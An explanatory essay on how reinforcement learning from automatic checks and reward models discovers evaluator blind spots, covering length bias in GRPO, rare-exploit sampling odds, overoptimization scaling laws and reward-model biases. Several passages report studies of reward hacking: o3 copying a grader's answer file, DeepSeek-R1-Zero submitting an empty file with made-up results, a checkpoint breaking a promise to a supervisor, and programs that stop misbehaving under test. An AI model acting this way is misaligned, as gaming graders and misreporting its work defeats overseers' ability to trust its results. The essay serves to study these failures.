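A change to only a few tokens can still be substantial. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) studied models trained to solve mathematics problems with an automatic check as the evaluator. Training hardly changed between 83% and 98% of token positions, depending on the method. The team then had the base model write solutions, and replaced some of its tokens with the trained model's choices where the two models disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, or 4%, raised accuracy on a competition exam from 8% to over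 25%, as high as the trained model's own score. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to 8%.

Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader but led to different lines of reasoning. The trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's top three, even where their predictions differed most. Training on correctness therefore worked much as tuning for style had, by shifting probability among tokens that the base model already ranked highly.

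The evaluator largely determines which tokens training changes. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared GRPO with training on written solutions. It found that GRPO changed fewer of the model's choices, mainly at tokens involved in calculation, keeping track of constraints, and decisions. Training on written solutions also changed how the model presented its answers. An automatic check on the final answer gives no points for praise, so w is zero and training doesn't reinforce praise, however many prompts allow it.

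### Length that no evaluator asked for

An algorithm can favour a superficial feature even if the evaluator is indifferent to it. In its original form, GRPO divides an answer's advantage A by the number of tokens in the answer, |y|:

$$\text{weight of each token} \;=\; \frac{A}{|y|}$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division by length biases training. If a correct answer has an advantage of 1, each token gets a weight of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so training favours short correct answers. For wrong answers, with an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.01 and −0.001. Training discourages each token of the long wrong answer a tenth as strongly, so the policy drifts towards longer wrong answers. The reward here depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so no evaluator has expressed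 a preference about length.

The researchers found the same division by length in all five open-source versions of PPO they list, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of a fixed length, so dividing by the length treats every block alike.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of by the answer's length. It also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. When they compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward began rising more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, without hurting accuracy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero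 model also wrote increasingly long answers during training, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that some of that growth may have come from the division by length.

Other work supports the diagnosis but differs on how much the effect matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested a simpler training method that spreads credit in a similar way, and found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as fairly small in GRPO, because correct and incorrect answers roughly balance within each step, but stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, gives every token equal weight across all answers. *λ-GRPO* (2025)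 describes both DAPO and Dr. GRPO as partial remedies.

When answers grow longer, developers can look for the cause by checking whether the score rises with length. If it does, the evaluator probably favours longer answers, or the extra text is useful. If the score stays flat as answers grow, the algorithm is more likely to be the cause. The evaluator and the algorithm can also both contribute. Singhal and colleagues used one of the PPO libraries in which Liu and colleagues later found the unwanted division. That division may have contributed to the longer answers in their experiments, but it can't explain why their reward models gave those answers higher scores.

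### When readers do want structure

Evaluators prefer some superficial features because they are useful. Numbered steps make a program easier to install, and a longer explanation may contain more information. Such a preference is a blind spot only when evaluators overrate the feature.

A preference for lists seems to be one of the more defensible ones. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When they rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs that differed in structure, but on more than half of those that differed in vagueness or jargon.

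Preferences also depend on the audience. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for finding out what raters in a dataset favour without deciding in advance what to look for. They report that Reddit users like informality and jokes, while annotators for PRISM and for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data dislike them. A model trained on pooled ratings can therefore learn a style that suits only the larger group.

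Comparisons alone can't show whether a shared preference is justified. Ferrara and colleagues prove that annotators would make exactly the same choices whether a feature really makes answers better or they all overrate it by the same amount. Developers therefore need other evidence, such as whether readers can complete a task with the answer, or must decide for themselves how much of the feature they want.

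Training can overgeneralize even a justified preference. Suppose lists raise an answer's score by 0.3 on 70% of prompts and lower it by 0.2 on the other 30%, and every rater judges both cases correctly. The average gain is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.15. If half the answers contain lists, the push towards using them everywhere is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, while the push to avoid them where they lower the score is only 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.015. Training may therefore teach the general habit before the exceptions. If it stops at that stage, the model could answer a message about a death in the family with bullet points.

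## How does random sampling turn up flaws that nobody knew about?

Praise and bulleted lists appear in so many of a model's answers that training quickly reflects how evaluators score them. Other blind spots involve answers that the model gives perhaps once in 10,000 attempts and that raters and developers may never have seen. Training can find these blind spots too, because it randomly samples a great many answers and scores every one.

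### The odds of hitting a rare flaw

Researchers call this practice of trying varied answers "exploration". In language-model training, much of the variety comes from sampling each token at random, and developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature (T). Software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and higher ones make unlikely tokens more likely.

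Suppose an answer exploits a flaw only if it contains two unusual tokens, each with a 1% probability where the usual token has 99%. At a sampling temperature of 1, this happens once in 10,000 answers. At 0.7 it happens about once in 500,000, and at 1.3 about once in 1,200. Developers can't simply raise the temperature, because that also garbles ordinary answers.

Sampling more answers can add variety. A run that samples 16 answers to each of 10,000 prompts produces 160,000 answers, about as many as the PPO stage of Llama 2. An exploit with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any one answer should appear about 16 times, and the chance that it never appears is roughly 1 in 9 million. The table compares this run with one of 5 million answers, about the number scored in Meta's experiment with Love reactions.

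| Probability of the exploit | Expected hits in 160,000 answers | Chance of at least one | Expected hits in 5 million answers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 | over 99.9% | 500 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 | 80% | 50 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.16 | 15% | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0016 | 0.2% | 0.05 | 5% |

If an evaluator has 1,000 different flaws, and each has a 1 in a million chance of turning up in a given answer, the policy will hit one about once every 1,000 answers, or about 160 times in the smaller run. Nobody could say in advance which flaws it will hit.

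### From one lucky answer to a habit

Training can strongly reinforce an exploit that is sampled only once. Suppose GRPO samples 16 answers to a hard prompt, and only the one that exploits the flaw scores 1. The rest score 0, so the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The exploit's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about 3.9, and each of the other answers gets about −0.26. The exploit's advantage is largest when honest attempts fail. If eight honest answers also scored 1, it would drop to 0.88, the same as theirs.

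Now suppose each update multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(0.1), an increase of about 10%. Rising from 1 in 10,000 to even odds takes

$$n \;=\; \frac{\ln 9{,}999}{0.1} \;\approx\; 92 \text{ updates}$$

An exploit that starts in 1 in 10,000 answers reaches 1% of answers after 46 updates, 50% after 92 and 99% after 138. A developer who read 50 answers after update 46 would have a 40% chance of seeing it. Starting at 1 in a million adds only 46 updates. A KL penalty stops the growth at the equilibrium worked out earlier, which is about 69% of answers for an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 and is worth 1 point at β = 0.1.

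Plain gradient steps start much more slowly. As in the frequency argument, the average step is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is 2,500 times smaller when the exploit's probability p is 1 in 10,000 than when it is 50%. With a learning rate that moves the logit by 0.1 per update at 50%, the exploit would need about 25,000 updates to get there from 1 in 10,000. Half of those updates would be needed just to reach 1 in 5,000, because most updates contain no example of the exploit to reinforce.

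Real training probably falls between these two figures. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives a lone success in a group of 16 about four times the weight it would otherwise have. Common optimizers also enlarge the steps of parameters whose recent gradients have been small. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 10,000 answers, so luck alone may lead one run to pick it up much earlier than an identical run.

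The 16 hits would probably come on 16 different prompts, so the model will learn to use the exploit regularly only if reinforcing it on one prompt makes it more likely on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that this can happen even between tasks. The experimenters trained models in an environment built for studying reward hacking, then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. One 8-billion-parameter model hacked 3% of the time after learning from written examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 3% before either kind of training to 38% after both.

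Repeated rounds of training can find exploits that are too rare to sample all at once. Suppose an exploit needs four unusual steps, each with a probability of 1%, so a policy would produce the whole sequence once in 100 million answers. If each step earns a little reward on its own, the policy can learn them one after another. At the growth rate above, a step goes from 1% to 50% in 46 updates, so learning all four takes about 184 updates.

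### Exploits that surprised their designers

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour, most of them told by the researchers involved. One is about the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object. In many of the others, a search also found a high score that its designers hadn't foreseen.

| Task | What earned a high score | What the search found |
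|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners, a boat-racing game | Points for hitting targets | Circling in a lagoon to hit three targets each time they reappeared, which scored about 20% more than human players |
| Battles in StarCraft II | Damage to enemy units | Letting enemies' shields regenerate in order to damage them again |
| Hide-and-seek in simulated physics | Finding the other team or staying hidden | "Surfing" on boxes to get into shelters, and pushing ramps through the outer wall |
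| Evolving an electronic oscillator | A steady signal | A circuit that amplified radio waves from nearby computers |
| Writing varied programming puzzles | A language model's labels for the skills each puzzle needs | Comments listing skills that the code didn't use |
| Finding prompts that make a chatbot respond unsafely | A classifier's estimate that the response is unsafe | Prompts that made the classifier mistake safe responses for unsafe ones |

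The hide-and-seek teams found their exploits in stages. Hiders first learned to block doorways, then seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps, and box surfing came only after several more rounds of adaptation. Each new strategy changed what the other team could gain from a random variation.

A rising score can hide a flaw. In an early StarCraft II experiment, rewards went up and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they watched the games, they saw that the units had learned to run outside the area where the policy controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought well.

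More capable algorithms can find flaws that weaker ones miss. One task in the dungeon game NetHack is to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. An agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier ones, but never left the first level. It ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make monsters appear to change shape, and waited until one next to it looked like the Oracle. The task counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had missed this trick. The researchers had given the agent an extra reward for what a language model rated as progress, and they speculate that this led it to explore further and reach rarer parts of the game.

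The starting policy also affects whether an agent learns to exploit a flaw. OpenAI trained Minecraft agents that could collect the reward for an item by making it appear in their inventory without crafting it. An agent pretrained on a broad range of human play learned to do this, but one pretrained only on the opening minutes of games, where people reliably craft basic tools, did not. The researchers suspect that the second agent already knew the proper method well enough to go on and earn larger rewards that require real tools.

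Dharna and colleagues chose these cases because they were surprising, so we can't infer from the collection how often training finds exploits. Many of the cases also come from games and simulations, where trying a new action is easy and a program computes the score.

### What sampling doesn't reach

Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to one meaningless string of 20 tokens, and the policy gives each of those tokens a probability of 1 in 1,000. The string then has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, so no training run will ever sample it. The flaw stays harmless unless parts of the string also raise the score.

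The same limit applies to good answers. If all 16 answers in a group score 0, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the prompt. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this shortage of reward as especially severe when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model. Agents win NetHack so rarely that rewarding only wins teaches them nothing. Researchers therefore reward the game's score, and the resulting agents stay on the early levels killing monsters.

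Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. They often measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), an influential earlier study found that training with automatic checks often raised pass@1 but left pass@k at large k unchanged or even lower. This suggests that training mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find.

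*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examined the losses using 3,000 mathematics prompts and found them concentrated on problems that the untrained model rarely solved. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in only 15% of groups of 16, so training usually cannot reinforce it. Meanwhile, updates from other prompts can make it rarer. If its probability fell to 1 in 10,000, pass@256 would drop from 92% to 2.5%. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such prompts preserved the rare solutions.

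The curriculum paper agrees that ordinary training gets stuck but argues that this limit isn't fixed. It proposes adding outside structure, such as a suitable order of problems, so that the model earns rewards before it faces the hardest ones. Dharna and colleagues point to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It rediscovered openings people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for openings nobody had known. Self-play has an advantage here because every game has a winner, so there is always something to reinforce.

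Some of the disagreement results from the size of k, the number of attempts. An answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts, so researchers running a test of that size would probably conclude that the model can't produce it. But a training run with 160,000 samples would produce such an answer once or twice on average. An ability or exploit that seems new after training may therefore have been in the model already, but very rare.

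If exploits mostly start as rare behaviours of the untrained model, developers could look for them before training by sampling many thousands of its answers and reading the ones that score highest. This would miss exploits that develop in stages during training.

Exploration also tends to shrink during training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this loss of diversity among the standard problems of the method. Suppose two exploits earn the same score, but one starts out 100 times as common as the other. If training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, the common one ends up in 99% of answers and the rare one in 1%. Plain gradient steps widen the gap because they strengthen the common one more often. Training can therefore settle on the first blind spot it finds and leave others unexploited.

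Dharna and colleagues retell an extreme case from OpenAI, where a team accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment. The model steered every story it began to a wedding party. Paul Christiano, who led the team, suggested that the reward model classified weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. Once nearly every story ended at a wedding, the GPT model hardly ever sampled anything that might have scored better.

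### When the search stops being blind

Blind search can even produce behaviour that depends on whether a test is under way. In a 2001 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, researchers tested self-replicating programs in isolation and discarded any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The programs had no concept of a test, but some evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs, and so survived.

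A language model may have learned that graders exist and what they tend to check, in which case it no longer has to find each exploit separately by chance. Suppose this knowledge leads it to try a new exploit in 20% of answers instead of 1 in 10,000. At the growth rate used above, the exploit would appear in half of answers after 14 updates instead of 92.

Models that use tools can also find flaws by inspecting files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly or by a shortcut. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log file. Instead, it listed a folder's contents, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its work, saw that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with made-up results.

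R1-Zero took shortcuts at a rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The two models have the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from written examples. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning finds exploits, but the models differ in everything that happened after pretraining. The samples were also small. Each model was tested on 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks, for a total of 180 tasks, so the percentages would correspond to 25 exploits for R1-Zero and one for V3.

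*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) treats findings from a single model family as specific to that family, and the same caution applies here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, which suggests that post-training can also make a model reluctant to cheat. The company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), provides better evidence that DeepSeek's training itself found flaws. It reports reward hacking when the developers used a reward model for helpfulness, and warns that such hacking can lower performance on complex reasoning.

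In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can exploit a flaw that training never rewarded. They invented 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 synthetic documents that described these biases as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first with written examples and then with reinforcement learning, and held back the other five. One of those five was scoring poems higher when they are followed by extra rhymes about the task itself.

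| Stage | Exploits the 47 trained biases | Exploits the 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After reading the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After written examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

These are shares of the answers in which a bias could apply. Reading about the biases hardly changed the model's behaviour, but once training rewarded it for exploiting some of them, it began to exploit the others too. It also picked up new biases from news articles in its prompt, more so when the biases were those of reward models than when they were those of, for example, mathematicians. The effect was much weaker without the documents, so the model was apparently using what it had read.

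The experiment shows that such generalization is possible, but the researchers made it easy. They told the model what graders liked, and produced the written examples by instructing a model to maximize its score. The reward was also artificial, because real reward models penalize these quirks. The model could learn to exploit the biases without these examples, but they helped ensure that it tried the relevant behaviour during reinforcement learning. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a public version of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

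Ordinary training may produce a similar tendency without anyone planting it. Working out what the grader rewards can raise the score on almost any task, so by the frequency argument training should strongly reinforce it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes this from reward hacking, which a model can do without any concept of a grader, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit.

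A model that pleases its grader usually looks the same as one that does what its developers want, so the researchers created cases where the grader and the developers wanted different things. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy wrote code in the style its grader preferred, the model was following the grader. Other versions of the experiment replaced OpenAI's leadership with users or a fictional European law.

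Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved stages) of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models on average sided with the grader more often as training went on. Their preferences among the other parties changed much less.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the main change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

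The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack coding tests. The one based on gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the models seem to have learned something more general about satisfying graders.

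The evidence that this tendency grows during ordinary training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was weaker and less consistent on some tests, including one with more realistic coding exercises. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four tests it showed the model trained to please the user leaning slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. Such a consistent error could inflate the absolute figures, but would not easily explain why the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints.

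## How does a reward model carry raters' quirks to answers no one has rated?

Random sampling keeps producing answers that no rater has seen, and the reward model has to score each one. It does this by generalizing from the rated answers to estimate how people would judge the new ones. This generalization makes the reward model useful, but it can also spread a quirk in raters' judgement to answers no one has checked.

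The network first turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called features. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 features as a typical length for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 12,288 for GPT-3. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Every possible answer has features, so every answer gets a score, even if it is unlike anything the raters compared. The score doesn't indicate how many similar comparisons it is based on, if any.

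### How a mild preference for length becomes a large one

Suppose a reward model has only two features, accuracy (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) and length in hundreds of words:

$$r = a \times \text{accuracy} + b \times \text{length}$$

Raters compare answers of 100 to 300 words. When two answers are equally long, they choose the correct one 73% of the time, so a is 1. When two answers are equally accurate, they choose one that is 100 words longer 55% of the time, so b is 0.2. The fitted model then gives these scores:

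| | 100 words | 300 words | 600 words | 1,000 words | 2,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Between 100 and 300 words, even the longest wrong answer scores below the shortest correct one, so a developer who tested the model on new comparisons from that range would find nothing wrong. But a wrong answer of 1,000 words outscores a correct one of 300 by 0.4 points, and at β = 0.1 that gap multiplies the wrong answer's odds against the correct one by 55. Readers might lose patience after 400 words, but no rater saw an answer that long, so the model extends the slope it learned on shorter ones.

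A real reward model is nonlinear, so its scores might level off or fall as answers get longer, and the raters' comparisons don't determine which will happen.

### What the comparisons leave open

In that example, accuracy and length varied separately, so fitting could separate their effects. Now suppose the correct answer in every pair was also 100 words longer, and raters chose it 77% of the time. Any two weights that add up to 1.2 fit these choices equally well, but different weights give very different predictions for a pair in which the correct answer is shorter.

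| Weights | Correct answer wins when 100 words longer | Correct answer wins when 100 words shorter |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.2, b = 0 | 77% | 77% |
| a = 1, b = 0.2 | 77% | 69% |
| a = 0, b = 1.2 | 77% | 23% |

With the last set of weights, the reward model scores answers only by length, yet it predicts the raters' choices perfectly. A million more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that comparisons can identify only the weights that affect the difference between two answers in a pair. To separate accuracy from length, raters have to compare short correct answers with long wrong ones. With thousands of features, no one can arrange every such contrast.

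When the ratings don't determine which answer a reward model scores higher, the pretrained network it was built on may. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The researchers had each model score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

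They then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the Llama version ranked words about achievement higher and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a version built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. One-word answers are an unusual test, and the models trained for it had only 2 or 3 billion parameters. But the raters can't have caused these differences, because every version learned from the same ratings.

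### Copied bias, false inference and arbitrary scores

A reward model can give a bad answer a high score because raters overrate answers like it, because it shares features with answers that raters were right to like, or because it is so different from anything they compared that its score is close to arbitrary.

Reward models copy raters' preference for lists, whether or not it is justified. In the rewritten pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used, the models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed. The models' preference for jargon looks more like a false inference. In their training data, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. People liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs, where it came without other advantages, but the models still favoured it. Jargon may often accompany expertise in ordinary answers, and the models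 could have learned to reward the vocabulary.

Across the five features in the study (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The human figures are noisy because they come from 100 pairs per feature, with three judgements each. Overall, reward models favoured agreeable answers about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on roughly 40% of the individual pairs.

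Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, mentions models that repeat rare tokens because these happen to trigger high scores, for example by answering with the word "Javascript" over and over. Raters had probably never compared such an answer with a normal one, because the starting model hardly ever wrote answers like that.

The source of an error affects whether developers can detect it. Lambert describes a test by Anthropic, which split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of them. If the policy's score from that model keeps rising but its score from the other does not, the policy is exploiting something peculiar to the first model. A bias that most raters share would appear in both halves of the data, so both scores would rise and the test would not detect it.

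### What a fixed scorer adds to the search

A reward model scores answers faster than a person can. At one minute per summary, a person working full-time would have needed about 17 years to score the 2 million summaries in OpenAI's 2019 experiments.

A reward model is also more consistent than human raters. Each person's choice is so noisy that detecting a 51% lean among raters takes around 10,000 comparisons. A reward model that has learned the same lean scores the favoured answer 0.04 points higher every time, so scoring a single pair that differs only in that feature is enough to measure the full effect. Training still has to deal with the other differences between sampled answers, but the reward model adds no noise of its own.

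A reward model doesn't get tired, but it can learn from ratings that people gave when they were tired. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if raters judge differently under stress, their ratings mix judgements made in different states, and the reward model fits that mixture. Any bias that stress added would then affect how the model scores new answers, long after the stress had ended.

A person who reads "Great question!" for the hundredth time that day will probably start to discount it, and may wonder why every answer begins the same way. A fixed reward model scores each answer separately, so it rewards the hundredth compliment as much as the first. As the policy uses a trick more and more, the trick keeps raising the score by the same amount, though it might have become less effective with human judges.

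The same properties help developers. A fixed scorer doesn't make the careless mistakes that people do, and developers can test it on thousands of rewritten answers before training begins. Running the same test with people would be slow and expensive.

### The gold-model experiment

To measure when optimization starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are too expensive and noisy for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth.

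The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The policy never had access to the gold scores, but the researchers tracked them throughout.

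The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed too at first, then levelled off and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold score's gain G:

$$G_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad G_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Here a sets the initial gain, and b measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gold score. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-N. The gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75, even though the proxy rates those answers more highly. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results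 for up to 60,000.

One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model evidently has blind spots too. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

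Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimized answers drift away from those the proxy learned from. They give the example of length, which may indicate quality throughout the training data but not beyond it. They had seen optimized policies in the same setting write very long answers when a short one would have been better. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy would be 1 point above average on the gold score. Optimization would then raise the gold score half as much as the proxy score, but would never lower it.

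The experiment treats the gold model as right by definition, so a proxy that faithfully copied the gold model's biases would count as perfect. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labellers' mistakes are a further source of overoptimization that their curves don't capture.

### How good judgement generalizes

The rising part of each curve also comes from generalization. The proxies picked out better answers among many that the gold model had never labelled for them, so they must have learned something about quality that applied to new answers. If raters favour answers that correct mistakes about antibiotics, a reward model may learn to favour corrections about vaccines or tax law too.

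Larger proxies did this better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies hardly did better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

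A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, did not exploit the proxy any faster than the smaller one. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Only two policy sizes were compared, and both were far less capable than current models. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

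Replacing the reward model during training should help too. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers cover the same distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. Four stages would add about 1.4 × b × d. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, but OpenAI did get better summaries in its 2019 experiments by collecting new labels during training. Raters see the answers that exploit false inferences and arbitrary scores, so new ratings can correct these errors, but they won't correct a bias that the raters share.

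Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much data a given amount of optimization requires, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach on 128 new prompts, choosing from up to 8,192 answers.

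The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The plain logarithm fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and the two fits differed clearly only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the gold model's labels.

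In the theory behind the formula, the gain can't exceed a multiple of √min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence that developers allow and M is large. Beyond K ≈ log M, there is no more information about quality for further optimization to use. With ten times as many comparisons, developers can therefore usefully increase K by about 2.3, which for best-of-N means choosing from ten times as many answers. The gain grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human ratings or train a policy, so it is uncertain how closely RLHF follows this rule. They note that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model.

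### Biases in current reward models

The gold-model experiments show how errors grow under optimization, but not which errors today's reward models contain. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models for specific biases. Four are recent and score near the top of a standard benchmark. The fifth dates from 2023 and is based on an older network called DeBERTa.

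To measure length bias, they took school mathematics problems and paired a wrong answer with either a correct answer of about 170 words or a padded version of it of about 480 words. An unbiased model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. To measure overconfidence, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers on several benchmarks and recorded how much less often the model chose them over wrong answers. To measure sycophancy, they kept only questions that the reward model got right on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user.

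| Reward model | Chooses concise correct answer | Chooses padded correct answer | Accuracy lost through hedging | Sides with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |
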